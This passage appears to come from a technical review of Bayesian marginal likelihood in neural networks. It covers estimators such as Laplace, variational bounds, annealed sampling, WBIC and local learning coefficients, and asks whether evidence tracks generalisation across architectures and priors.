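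Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, found one case in which the evidence and the test error improved together. They studied deep linear networks learning from noisy labels, with the temperature setting how closely the network fits those labels. In a simple model of the data, both measures were best at zero temperature, where the network fits the noisy labels exactly. Both also improved as the ratio depth × examples / width increased, so deeper networks did better on both. The result requires fewer examples than input dimensions and label noise below a threshold. It comes from a first-order expansion in 1/width, which assumes that the ratio is small, and Hanin and Zlokapa describe their derivation as having a physicist's level of rigour.

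*Hyperparameters Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule* (Marion and Saad, 1994) solves the case of a linear perceptron student whose teacher can be varied gradually from linear to nonlinear. When the teacher is nonlinear, the student cannot reproduce it, and the settings with the highest evidence are not those with the best performance. Marion and Saad call the evidence "a misleading guide" in this case, but add that it may still be a useful way to choose the settings in some circumstances.

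The theory is also less reliable when the student cannot reproduce the teacher. Seung and colleagues found that the high-temperature calculation and the related approximation of averaging Z before taking its logarithm were very accurate for perceptrons that could match the teacher. For those that could not, both generally predicted the wrong shape for the learning curve, and raising the temperature could even lower the test error.

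### Assumptions about data and training

Nobody knows the process that labels natural images or text, and no student is likely to match it exactly. Barbier and colleagues reply that networks can approximate almost any function, so a teacher network is less of a special case than it seems. But a network with random weights is only one kind of function, and the calculations give averages over such teachers. Barbier and colleagues also point out that developers of large language models increase the number of weights and the amount of text in equal proportion, as their theory assumes, but acknowledge that these models are far more complex.

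Most of the calculations use inputs with no structure. Biehl calls this a kind of worst case, because real inputs often form clusters that already indicate their classes, whereas here only the labels carry information about the rule. Barbier and colleagues extended their theory to correlated Gaussian inputs and found that it also worked with MNIST images as inputs, but it still needs a teacher of the same architecture.

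The assumptions about training are just as strong. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain that the Bayesian approach describes networks after training with Langevin noise has reached equilibrium. It also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. According to Helias and colleagues, a theory of the equilibrium alone cannot describe subjects that depend on the course of training, such as online learning, transfer learning and curriculum learning, where the order of the examples matters.

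## How is free energy estimated in a large network?

Outside a few special cases, such as Gaussian process regression, the integral that defines F has no exact formula, so researchers have to estimate it. The definition suggests an obvious way, which is to draw m networks at random from the prior, calculate the likelihood of each, and take the average:

Z ≈ (1/m) Σ exp(−nLₙ(wᵢ))

This is correct on average, but almost all of the total comes from extremely rare draws. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider how often random initialisation would produce a network whose predictions are within a KL divergence of 0.01 of those of Pythia 31M, a trained language model with 31 million weights. They estimate about one draw in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Their method tends to underestimate such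 probabilities, and other networks might fit the text equally well, but the probability is so small that neither point makes the average usable.

Averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior becomes impractical even in much smaller models. Suppose each of d weights has a Gaussian prior, and the likelihood is a Gaussian with the same centre and half the width. Estimating this average with a relative error of 10% then takes about 100 × (5/3)ᵈ draws, or around 17,000 for 10 weights and more than 10²⁴ for 100.

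Drawing from the posterior instead doesn't help much. The posterior average of one over the likelihood is exactly 1/Z, which gives the harmonic mean estimator, but *Sample-efficient evidence estimation of score based priors for model selection* (2026) points out that this estimator has infinite variance. In the Gaussian example, the variance is infinite even with a single weight. Practical methods therefore either replace the posterior with a simpler distribution or move from the prior to the posterior in small steps.

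### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. Let ŵ be the weights with the highest posterior density, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, at ŵ, of the total loss minus the log prior. Treating the posterior as a Gaussian with this curvature gives

F ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) − log φ(ŵ) + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π

For the flexible coin model with 7 heads in 10 flips, this formula gives 7.12, and the exact value is 7.19. With 70 heads in 100 flips, the error is below 0.01.

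H has d² entries, which is a trillion for a network with a million weights. The diagonal version keeps only the d entries on the diagonal. The Kronecker version treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's block of H as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total.

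Ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H never lowers the estimate if the curvature is positive in every direction. In the earlier example, the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference. H has diagonal entries of 11 and off-diagonal entries of 10, so its determinant is 21. The diagonal approximation uses 121 instead, which adds ½ log(121/21), or 0.88, to the estimate of F. The full Laplace approximation is exact for this model, so all of the error comes from ignoring the off-diagonal entries.

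Even the full version fails at a singular minimum. Suppose that the total loss is nw⁴ with n = 10,000 and that w has a standard Gaussian prior. The second derivative of the loss is zero at its minimum, so H contains only the prior's curvature. The estimated complexity is therefore zero, but the true value is 2.6.

### Many solutions and one peak

The Laplace approximation also accounts for only one solution. Lotfi and colleagues show this with data drawn from a Gaussian with mean sin(w) and variance 1. The prior on w is uniform between −α and α. Because the sine repeats every 2π, the number of solutions within the prior's range grows in proportion to its width.

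Suppose 100 observations have an average of 0.5. The total loss is then a constant plus 50(sin w − 0.5)², which has two minima in each period, at w = π/6 and w = 5π/6. Each minimum has a curvature of 75, so each posterior peak has an effective width of √(2π/75), or about 0.289. The Laplace approximation takes one peak and divides its width by the width of the prior, which gives an Occam factor of 0.289/(2α). The table shows how much this factor adds to F beyond the loss at the best fit, alongside the exact value.

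| α | Solutions inside the prior | Exact addition to F | Laplace addition to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 2 | 2.37 | 3.08 |
| 10π | 20 | 2.37 | 5.38 |
| 100π | 200 | 2.37 | 7.68 |

As the prior widens, the true marginal likelihood stays the same because the extra peaks exactly offset the lower prior density, but the Laplace estimate falls in inverse proportion to the prior's width. Choosing α by this estimate would therefore select the narrowest prior that still contains a solution, even though wider priors explain the data equally well.

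Neural networks have many such copies. Reordering the hidden units of a layer does not change the network's function, so a layer of 16 units has 16! equivalent versions of every solution. If their peaks do not overlap, an estimate from one peak puts F too high by log 16!, or 31. For a layer of 100 units the excess is 364. This error penalises wide networks regardless of how well they explain the data. One could correct for the reorderings by hand, but not for solutions that differ in less obvious ways.

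### The variational bound

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution q from a convenient family and uses the variational free energy as an upper bound on F:

F ≤ (average total loss under q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

q is usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, with an adjustable mean and variance. Each training step draws weights from q, calculates the loss on a batch of examples, and adjusts the means and variances to reduce the right-hand side. With a Gaussian prior, the KL term has an exact formula. The method needs several passes through the data, whereas the Laplace approximation is a single calculation after ordinary training.

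The bound exceeds F by the KL divergence of q from the posterior. In the two-weight example, this excess is 0.88 for the best independent Gaussians, the same as for the diagonal Laplace approximation. In the sin(w) example, a q that covers only one of the 20 peaks overestimates F by about log 20, or 3.0. Lotfi and colleagues still expect the bound to be better than Laplace for irregular posteriors, because it uses the average loss over a region instead of the curvature at one point.

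In singular models, the gap grows with the amount of data n. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, collect cases in which the lowest variational free energy grows as λ_vfe log n, where λ_vfe is at least as large as the learning coefficient λ. The gap is then about (λ_vfe − λ) log n.

A small gap does not guarantee good predictions either, because the error of the forecast averaged over q falls as λ_vge/n, and λ_vge generally differs from λ_vfe. If λ_vge is larger, a nearly perfect bound on F can come with a high test loss. Wei and Lau cite results showing that either coefficient can be larger in linear networks, depending on the layer sizes and the true rank. Nobody knows which case is typical of nonlinear networks.

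### From the prior to the posterior in small steps

Annealed importance sampling moves from the prior to the posterior in stages, using a sequence of inverse temperatures 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K = 1. Each run goes as follows.

1. Draw w from the prior and set a running score to 1.
2. Multiply the score by exp(−(β₁ − β₀) nLₙ(w)).
3. Move w by a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk whose long-run distribution is the tempered posterior at β₁.
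4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining rung of the ladder.

The average of the final scores over many runs is an unbiased estimate of Z. With a single rung, this is the simple average over prior draws, and adding rungs makes the scores less variable. Because F is minus the logarithm of Z, an unbiased but noisy estimate of Z gives an F that is too high on average. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the same ladder but moves a population of networks together. At intervals it copies the networks with high scores and discards those with low scores.

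These methods take a lot of computation because a standard MCMC step uses the whole training set to decide whether to accept each move. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues called using small batches here an open problem, and wrote that sampling methods had not yet succeeded in estimating the marginal likelihood of networks with millions of weights. Unlike the Laplace and variational methods, these methods also do not provide a gradient of the estimate with respect to the prior's settings.

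A first-order phase transition, like the one in the binary perceptron, can make the ladder fail completely. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, tested sequential Monte Carlo on a posterior with a broad slab and a narrow spike that contained 90% of the probability. In every dimension from 10 to 500, the estimate of log Z was too low by about 2.3, or log 10, which is the error expected if the population found only the slab. The usual check on sample quality did not detect the problem, because it only assesses samples within the region that the population has found.

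Yallup's method, quenched ensemble sampling, lowers a ceiling on the total loss instead of raising β. It measures what share of the prior lies below each ceiling and adds up the contributions to Z. It softens the hard ceiling used in nested sampling, a related older method, because a hard ceiling makes sampling slow in high dimensions. On the spike-and-slab problem, its estimates agreed with the exact answer to within the variation between runs. On a simple Gaussian with 10,000 dimensions, where there is no transition, the ladder of temperatures was more accurate.

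Yallup then compared tanh and ReLU activations in real networks with two hidden layers of 16 units and between 528 and 1,280 weights. The table gives F for ReLU minus F for tanh on five small classification data sets, so a positive number favours tanh.

| Data set | Quenched sampling | Sequential Monte Carlo | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | −6.0 | −6.2 | +2.3 |
| Heart | +7.7 | +7.7 | +19.6 |
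| Sonar | +5.3 | +5.2 | +15.7 |
| Australian | +10.5 | +10.6 | +36.9 |
| Red wine | −37.3 | −37.9 | +15.9 |

The two samplers' estimates of the difference agree to within 0.6 on every data set. The samplers share MCMC steps but follow different paths, so the agreement is good evidence that both estimates are close to the true difference. The Laplace approximation gives the other activation the lower F on two of the five data sets and exaggerates the difference on the other three. The networks are tiny, so their size does not explain these errors. Even with accurate estimates, the activation with the lower F had a slightly higher test loss on the glass, sonar and red wine data.

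### Thermodynamic integration and WBIC

Thermodynamic integration, introduced earlier, uses the identity

F = ∫₀¹ E_β[nLₙ(w)] dβ

*Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a set of β values, run MCMC at each until it converges, average the total loss over the samples, and calculate the area under the curve of average loss against β, for example with the trapezoid rule.

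Apart from sampling error, the main difficulty is the spacing of the β values. In the coin example with 7 heads in 10 flips, the average loss drops from 10 at β = 0 to 7.61 at β = 0.2, and then only to 6.55 at β = 1. Five evenly spaced values give F = 7.31. Moving them to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 gives 7.25, which halves the error. The curve for a network is much steeper near zero, because the excess loss grows roughly as λ/β as β falls, until the prior limits it. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) compares the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule with Bayesian quadrature, which fits a Gaussian process to the averages. Bayesian quadrature works with any spacing and also estimates the error.

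WBIC replaces the whole curve with one point. The average loss falls steadily as β rises, so at exactly one β between 0 and 1 it equals the area under the curve, which is F. Watanabe proved that for large n this value is close to 1/log n. The criterion is therefore

WBIC = E_β[nLₙ(w)] at β = 1/log n

Substituting β = 1/log n into the approximation nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β gives nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, the two leading terms of the free energy formula. One does not need to know λ in advance. For the coin, WBIC is 6.99 and F is 7.19 after 10 flips; after 100 flips, they are 63.25 and 63.26.

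WBIC needs only one chain instead of one for each β, and that chain samples a flatter distribution than the posterior, since β is 0.09 at 50,000 examples. However, WBIC leaves out most of the terms in F that do not grow with n. In Fong and Holmes's experiment, widening the prior raised F by 4.5 for the straight-line model, but it would hardly have changed WBIC, because the data still outweigh either prior at β = 1/log n. This omission makes WBIC a worse estimate of F, but the omitted part has little to do with later predictions. The chain must still explore all the important regions of weight space, which is not realistic in a large network.

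### Sampling around one trained network

Local methods give up on the whole of weight space and describe the region around one trained solution w*. The local free energy has the same expansion as the global one, nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n, where λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient. Rearranging the WBIC approximation gives an estimate of it:

λ̂ = nβ (E_β[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

(The version that Furman and Lau print divides by β where it should multiply.) The average runs over weights near w*. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses an MCMC method for this, but for large networks researchers usually choose stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which estimates each slope from a small batch of examples. Starting from w*, the sampler repeats the step

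w ← w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × (standard Gaussian noise)

ε is the step size and γ is the localisation strength, which pulls the sampler back towards w*. After discarding the early draws, one averages the batch losses, subtracts the loss at w*, and multiplies the difference by nβ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) recommends four to eight independent chains with 200 to 1,000 draws each.

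SGLD has no accept-or-reject step, so it isn't guaranteed to sample the right distribution. Furman and Lau compared it with a full-gradient method that has this step, in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two gave nearly identical estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones.

The estimate is biased if the multiplicity m is above 1, since its expected value is then about λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ). For the loss (w₁w₂)² at n = 10,000, even a perfect sampler with a uniform prior gives 0.39 instead of 0.5. The grokking paper suggests estimating λ at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and extrapolating to 1/log(nβ) = 0.

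The estimate λ̂ can also be wrong because the formula assumes that w* is a minimum, and training often stops before reaching one. The sampler can then find weights with a lower loss than w*, which lowers λ̂ and can even make it negative.

Converting λ̂ back to F multiplies any error in λ̂ by log n. If λ is 1,000 and the estimate is off by 5%, the local free energy at 50,000 examples is off by about 540. The expansion also leaves out the constant term, which depends on the prior and on the curvature around w*.

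### Step size and localisation strength

A calculation for a quadratic loss shows why the settings matter. Suppose that one direction has curvature h per example, so the sampler sees a curvature of nβh. With exact sampling, this direction should add ½ to λ̂, but the localisation term reduces this to

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

If nβh is 100, the contribution is 0.495 with γ = 1 and 0.25 with γ = 100. A strong pull therefore removes the shallower directions from the count. With a weak pull, the sampler may move into a different region, and the estimate is no longer local.

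The step size separately biases the estimate. Without γ and small-batch noise, a long chain gives ½ / (1 − εnβh/4) instead of ½. This is 0.51 when εnβh is 0.1, and 1 when it is 2. The sampler diverges when εnβh is 4 or more. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and at that step size a direction a million times shallower needs a million times as many steps to settle. A chain that is too short barely moves in the shallow directions, so its estimate is too low.

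In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, changing only γ and the step size changed the estimates for a single trained network by orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that estimates are difficult to compare with theoretical values, and that comparisons between networks require the same settings. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* treats the localisation radius as the scale at which one measures the loss surface, so changing the radius changes the quantity being estimated. It treats chain length only as a check on consistency.

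### A benchmark with known answers

Furman and Lau tested SGLD on deep linear networks by comparing its estimate at a random solution with the smallest coefficient of any solution, which may be lower than the true coefficient at that random solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by constructing two kinds of solution whose coefficients are known. The first kind has the lowest coefficient possible for the network, and they tested it in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights. The second kind is less degenerate, and its coefficient is so laborious to calculate that they used networks of at most about 10,000 weights.

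The experiments covered five samplers, including ordinary SGLD and two versions of it that adapt the step size to each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. The main measure was the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ.

Every sampler estimated absolute values with an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of ordinary SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. The adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. SGLD consistently underestimated the lowest coefficients but was accurate for less degenerate solutions, whose coefficients the adaptive samplers overestimated.

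Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how many pairs of networks each sampler put in the correct order. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes. Rankings matter more than absolute values in most applications, such as following λ̂ during training. But the networks in the benchmark differed in depth and width, and ordering them may be easier than ordering two similar networks of the same size.

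Someone working with a real network does not know the correct answer, so they cannot choose the step size by measuring the error. The RMSProp version has a practical advantage because its failures are obvious. When the step is too large, the loss spikes and the estimates rise far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, whereas ordinary SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw the same difference when they sampled a single attention head in a small language model, although stable estimates there are not necessarily accurate.

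Current theory gives little support for local sampling. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss grows far from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption for any N above 1. The theorem behind λ̂ also assumes a bounded region, whereas the localisation term only makes distant weights less probable. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

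### Measuring the volume directly

λ describes how the volume of good weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens, while the estimator of Scherlis and Belrose measures the volume at one fixed tolerance. It takes a trained network as the anchor and defines its neighbourhood as the nearby networks whose predictions differ from the anchor's by a KL divergence below a cutoff, usually 0.01. The steps are simple.

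1. Choose a random direction u in weight space.
2. Search along it for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Repeat for k directions, and multiply the average of r(u)ᵈ by the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The neighbourhood contains only points connected to the anchor by a straight line that does not cross the cutoff. Each search takes a small number of forward passes, so the method uses far less compute than sampling with SGLD.

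The volume estimate from random directions is unbiased but, in a large network, almost always far too low. Suppose that a neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones dominate, so the distance to the boundary is nearly always about 1.41. With a million weights, this makes the estimate too low by a factor of about 10^350,000. The missing volume lies in directions so rare that no feasible number of draws would include one.

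Scherlis and Belrose therefore stretch the random directions towards the flatter axes and correct for the stretching. An unbiased estimate of a positive quantity is very unlikely to be much too high, so a larger result is almost certainly better, and they use this to choose between ways of stretching. In a network with 4,810 weights, the diagonal of the Hessian and the running averages kept by the Adam optimiser both worked well. Surprisingly, the full Hessian was hardly better than no stretching. Scherlis and Belrose also measure volume under the Gaussian distribution that initialised the weights, because some weights, such as those attached to pixels that are always blank, have no effect and would make the ordinary volume infinite.

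They say it is unclear how close the estimates are to the truth, and suggest thermodynamic integration with SGLD as a slower check. The estimates also depend on the cutoff. For Pythia 31M, the estimated volume scaled as the cutoff to the power d/2, as in a regular model, so a cutoff ten times smaller adds about 36 million to the negative log volume. Getting a local free energy from the volume would require a cutoff close to the posterior's own tolerance, which is about 1/n per example and much smaller than 0.01 for a large data set.

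### The prior and the choice of coordinates

An estimate of F can depend on how the weights are parameterised, even though the exact F stays the same if the prior changes to match. For the coin with 7 heads in 10 flips, replacing the probability of heads p with the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), changes the Laplace estimate from 7.12 to 7.21, while the exact F remains 7.19. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) explains that neither the Hessian nor its common Gauss–Newton approximation is invariant under such changes, and that this can make Laplace approximations unstable.

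Rescaling is the most common case in networks. The prediction w₁w₂x is the same when w₁ = w₂ = 1 and when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error and x has a mean square of 1, the sum of the second derivatives is 2n at the first point and about 100n at the second. Any measure based on curvature therefore gives the two points different values, although λ is ½ at both.

The sampler that estimates λ does not automatically share this invariance. In the example, the steepest direction is 50 times steeper at the second point, so SGLD needs a step 50 times smaller there. Furman and Lau rescaled the layers of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude and found that λ̂ stayed the same within statistical error. However, they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to undo the rescaling, which requires knowing what the rescaling was. Adaptive samplers have to learn the adjustment.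 The localisation term also changes under rescaling, so the invariance is only approximate when γ is large enough to affect the estimate.

The table compares the methods on these points.

| Estimate | Effect of a wider prior | Settings that matter | Effect of rescaling a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Adds log 10 per well-determined weight for a tenfold widening, even if new solutions appear | Form of H | Changes the estimate |
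| Variational bound | Much the same if q covers one peak | Family of q, length of training | Changes the estimate for independent Gaussians |
| Annealing and thermodynamic integration | Same as for the exact F, if sampling succeeds | Ladder of β, step size, chain length | None, if sampling succeeds |
| WBIC | Very small for well-determined weights | Step size, chain length | None, if sampling succeeds |
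| Local learning coefficient | None in theory, but γ acts as a prior | γ, step size, chain length | None in theory, small with an adapted step size |
| Local volume | Usually lowers the volume | Cutoff, stretching of directions | Changes the volume |

The variational bound depends on the choice of coordinates only through the family of distributions used to approximate the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues note that the bound itself is invariant in principle, but independent Gaussians in one set of coordinates are generally not independent Gaussians in another.

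Sensitivity to the prior matters most when comparing architectures. If two networks have 1 million and 2 million well-determined weights, making the prior ten times wider increases the Laplace estimate by 2.3 million more for the larger network than for the smaller one. Lotfi and colleagues found that changing the width of the prior could reverse the correlation between Laplace estimates and test accuracy, while having little effect on the accuracy itself.

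## Does the marginal likelihood pick the architecture that generalises best?

In the early 1990s MacKay found that Laplace estimates of the marginal likelihood followed the test error of small networks closely, as long as the prior suited the problem. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, applied the same idea to image networks and reported rank correlations of up to 97% between marginal likelihood and test accuracy. A year later Lotfi and colleagues repeated the comparison with other priors and found negative correlations. The two results are compatible because the groups chose their priors differently.

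### Laplace estimates for image networks

Immer and colleagues wanted to choose a network without holding out validation data, which practitioners normally use for this purpose. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), their algorithm computes a Laplace estimate of F and adjusts the hyperparameters to lower it. These are settings that ordinary training leaves fixed, here mainly the precision of each layer's Gaussian prior. After training, the user picks the architecture with the lowest final estimate of F.

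The table shows F per training example for two approximations of the curvature matrix H. The accuracy and test loss are for the networks tuned with the Kronecker approximation.

| Data set | Network | Test accuracy | Test log loss | F per example, Kronecker | F per example, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 98.4% | 0.053 | 0.158 | 0.553 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 99.5% | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.134 |
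| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 89.8% | 0.305 | 0.468 | 0.756 |
| FashionMNIST | Convolutional | 92.1% | 0.233 | 0.401 | 0.570 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.5% | 0.644 | 0.967 | 1.359 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 86.1% | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.876 |

Both estimates favour the network with the better test results on all three data sets, but their values of F differ widely. For the convolutional network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), they differ by 0.169 per image, while the Kronecker estimates for the two architectures are only 0.067 apart. Some of the 0.169 difference arises because each version tunes its own network. Even so, the correct ranking is no evidence that either value of F is accurate.

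The main test compared about 40 networks on each data set, using the diagonal version. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, these were convolutional networks and ResNets with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110. Spearman's rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 0.97 on both data sets. On FashionMNIST it was 0.69, probably because the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

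A correlation of 0.97 over such a wide range is less impressive than it looks, because many of the pairs are easy to order. For example, a network with two channels per layer is unlikely to generalise as well as one with 64. People usually have to choose between several good architectures, and the FashionMNIST result suggests that the marginal likelihood is less reliable for that choice.

Immer and colleagues also compared their tuning method with cross-validation. On six of eight small regression data sets, it matched or beat Bayesian methods with cross-validated settings. On the yacht data set, one of the two exceptions, the full-matrix version had a test loss of 5.89, against 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation. On CIFAR-10, their method raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 77.4% to 80.5%. It roughly doubled the training time, and in that time cross-validation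 could have tried only two settings.

### Adding up the training losses

Lyle and colleagues proposed a different shortcut in 2020, based on F being a sum of forecasting losses. In linear models and infinitely wide networks, gradient descent from a random start can produce exact samples from the posterior, so one can train on the first i − 1 examples, record the loss on example i, and repeat for every i. On average, the sum of these losses is an upper bound on F. In a test on MNIST with infinitely wide networks, this estimate favoured a convolutional network over a fully connected one.

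For ordinary networks, they replaced the sum with the total of the batch losses from a normal SGD training run, which takes much less compute. Among a handful of small networks on FashionMNIST, a lower total correlated with a lower test loss. They also trained a linear layer to combine the networks' outputs, and it gave more weight to the networks that did better on test data. They described this evidence as preliminary, and their theorems do not cover networks of finite width trained with SGD.

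During the first epoch every batch is new to the network, so its loss measures how well it predicts unseen data. These losses sum to the length of a code for the data, although the code uses SGD's single network instead of the posterior average. From the second epoch onwards the network has already trained on each example, so a low loss may only mean that it has memorised the answer. Later work by Ru and colleagues, reviewed in ICLR Blogposts, therefore kept only the losses from the last few epochs, or gave them more weight. This ranked architectures better than early stopping or extrapolated learning curves did, but the total no longer approximates F because it leaves out the early losses.

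### Where the exact marginal likelihood fails

An estimate of F can mislead because it is inaccurate or because F itself ranks the models wrongly. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in models whose F has an exact formula, so the error did not come from the Laplace approximation. In their comparison of Fourier models, described earlier, the log marginal likelihood at 100 data points was 53.8 for the order-3 model and 28.9 for the order-9 model, yet the order-9 model predicted better. (The logarithms are positive because the probability densities of continuous outputs can exceed 1.)

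A second example used a Gaussian process with a hyperparameter α, which controls how strongly the function's values at distant inputs depend on each other. When the model assumed the correct noise level, F was a reasonable guide to the best α. When it assumed twice the correct standard deviation, F was lowest with α close to zero, which gave the worst test predictions.

Choosing a model by F can also lead to overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues gave a Gaussian process a small neural network as its mean function, and tuned the network's weights to maximise the evidence on 50 points. The result fitted those points closely but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them. The tuned weights are part of the prior, and the evidence does not average over them. The Occam factor therefore does not penalise them, and tuning them by evidence is much like ordinary training. MacKay had advised researchers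 to look for new model structures whenever evidence and test error disagreed. Lotfi and colleagues warn that a broad enough search of this kind will eventually find a model with high evidence and poor predictions.

### Twenty-five networks under different priors

For real networks, Lotfi and colleagues followed the set-up of Immer and colleagues with 25 convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, except that they first fixed the prior precision at the same value for every layer of every network. They estimated F with the Kronecker version of the Laplace approximation and measured the test accuracy of predictions averaged over 20 draws from the Laplace posterior.

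With a prior precision of 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell towards 0.001, the correlation turned negative and grew steadily stronger, though the networks' accuracy hardly changed. The same reversal occurred on both data sets, and also when accuracy was measured for the single trained networks.

The prior has so much influence because, as explained earlier, widening it raises the Laplace estimate for every well-determined weight. Lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 adds 5.8 per weight, so 10,000 extra weights add 58,000, or 1.15 for each of the 50,000 training images. This is more than four times the difference between the convolutional network and the ResNet in the CIFAR-10 rows above. At a low precision, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the number of weights, and in this experiment the larger networks were usually more accurate.

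The experiment does not show how much of the reversal would remain with the exact F. A wider prior raises the exact F too, but the Laplace approximation also misses any new solutions that the wider prior makes plausible, and it ranked even Yallup's tiny networks unreliably. No one can run Yallup's samplers on a CIFAR network to check.

### Tuning the prior

Lotfi and colleagues then tuned the precisions during training, as Immer and colleagues had done, and the correlation became positive again. The reason is visible in the Laplace formula. Take a layer with k weights, squared length ‖w‖², prior precision δ and curvatures hⱼ of the training loss. With the weights and curvatures held fixed, the part of F that depends on δ is

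½δ‖w‖² − (k/2) log δ + ½ Σ log(hⱼ + δ)

Setting its slope to zero gives

δ‖w‖² = Σ hⱼ/(hⱼ + δ)

The right-hand side is the number of weights that the data determine better than the prior does. If a layer has 200 such weights and its weight vector has a squared length of 2, the best prior precision is 100. Tuning therefore matches the width of the prior to the size of the weights, so no network has its marginal likelihood lowered by a prior that is hundreds of times too wide.

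The correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy depends on how many precisions one tunes. With a single precision for the whole network, the correlation was positive across all 25 networks but negative among the convolutional networks alone. It was positive overall only because the set included ResNets, which had both higher marginal likelihood and higher accuracy. Tuning a separate precision for each layer gave a stronger correlation, which agrees with what MacKay had seen in his small networks.

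The result of Immer and colleagues holds up for the procedure they used, but their more general advice to simply pick the model with the higher marginal likelihood does not. Lotfi and colleagues point out that there is no rule for how many prior settings to tune before the ranking is trustworthy. Without such a rule, one has to check the ranking against test accuracy, which requires the held-out data that the method was meant to avoid needing.

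The correlation between evidence and test log likelihood also depended on the amount of data. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained six architectures, from LeNet with 62,000 weights to VGG19 with 20 million, on between 250 and 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. The correlation was positive for small training sets and negative for large ones. They attribute this to the early forecasts, as in the Fourier example. However, they estimated the evidence with the diagonal Laplace approximation, and the estimates fell as the number of weights rose, so a bias against large networks could have produced the same pattern.

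### The conditional marginal likelihood

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose to drop the early forecasts. The conditional log marginal likelihood (CLML) is the log probability of the later examples given the first m − 1:

CLML = log p(xₘ, …, xₙ|x₁, …, xₘ₋₁) = Fₘ₋₁ − Fₙ

If m is 1, this is the ordinary log marginal likelihood. If m is n, only the last forecast remains, and averaging over all orders of the data gives leave-one-out cross-validation. Fong and Holmes had used a similar quantity to reduce the prior's influence, and statisticians in the 1990s had used one to handle priors that do not integrate to one.

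Unlike F, the CLML depends on the order of the data. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips and only the last three flips are scored, the flexible coin model gives them a probability of 1/9 × 2/10 × 3/11, or 0.006, if they are the three tails, and 5/9 × 6/10 × 7/11, or 0.21, if they are all heads. The CLML can be averaged over many orders, but Lotfi and colleagues consider a single random split sufficient for a large data set.

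The CLML is also easier to estimate than F because it is an average over the posterior from the first m − 1 examples, rather than over the prior, where almost no network fits the data.

1. Train the network on 80% of the training data and fit a Laplace approximation there.
2. Rescale the covariance of that approximation, choosing the factor that gives the best accuracy on another 5%.
3. Draw 20 networks from it and calculate the average probability they give to the labels of the remaining 15%.

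In the Fourier example, the CLML of the last 16 of 100 points favours the order-9 model, as it should. (The paper gives 28.9 for that model and 11.45 for its rival. The first number repeats the model's full log marginal likelihood and is probably a misprint, because 16 points with the correct noise level cannot score above 22.)

Among the 25 CIFAR networks, the CLML correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior precision. The largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were accurate but overconfident, so their occasional mistakes greatly lowered the log probability. The correlation improved after Lotfi and colleagues recalibrated the networks' confidence. Estimates from SGLD samples instead of the Laplace approximation gave similar results, including the same outliers.

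### Is the CLML more than a validation loss?

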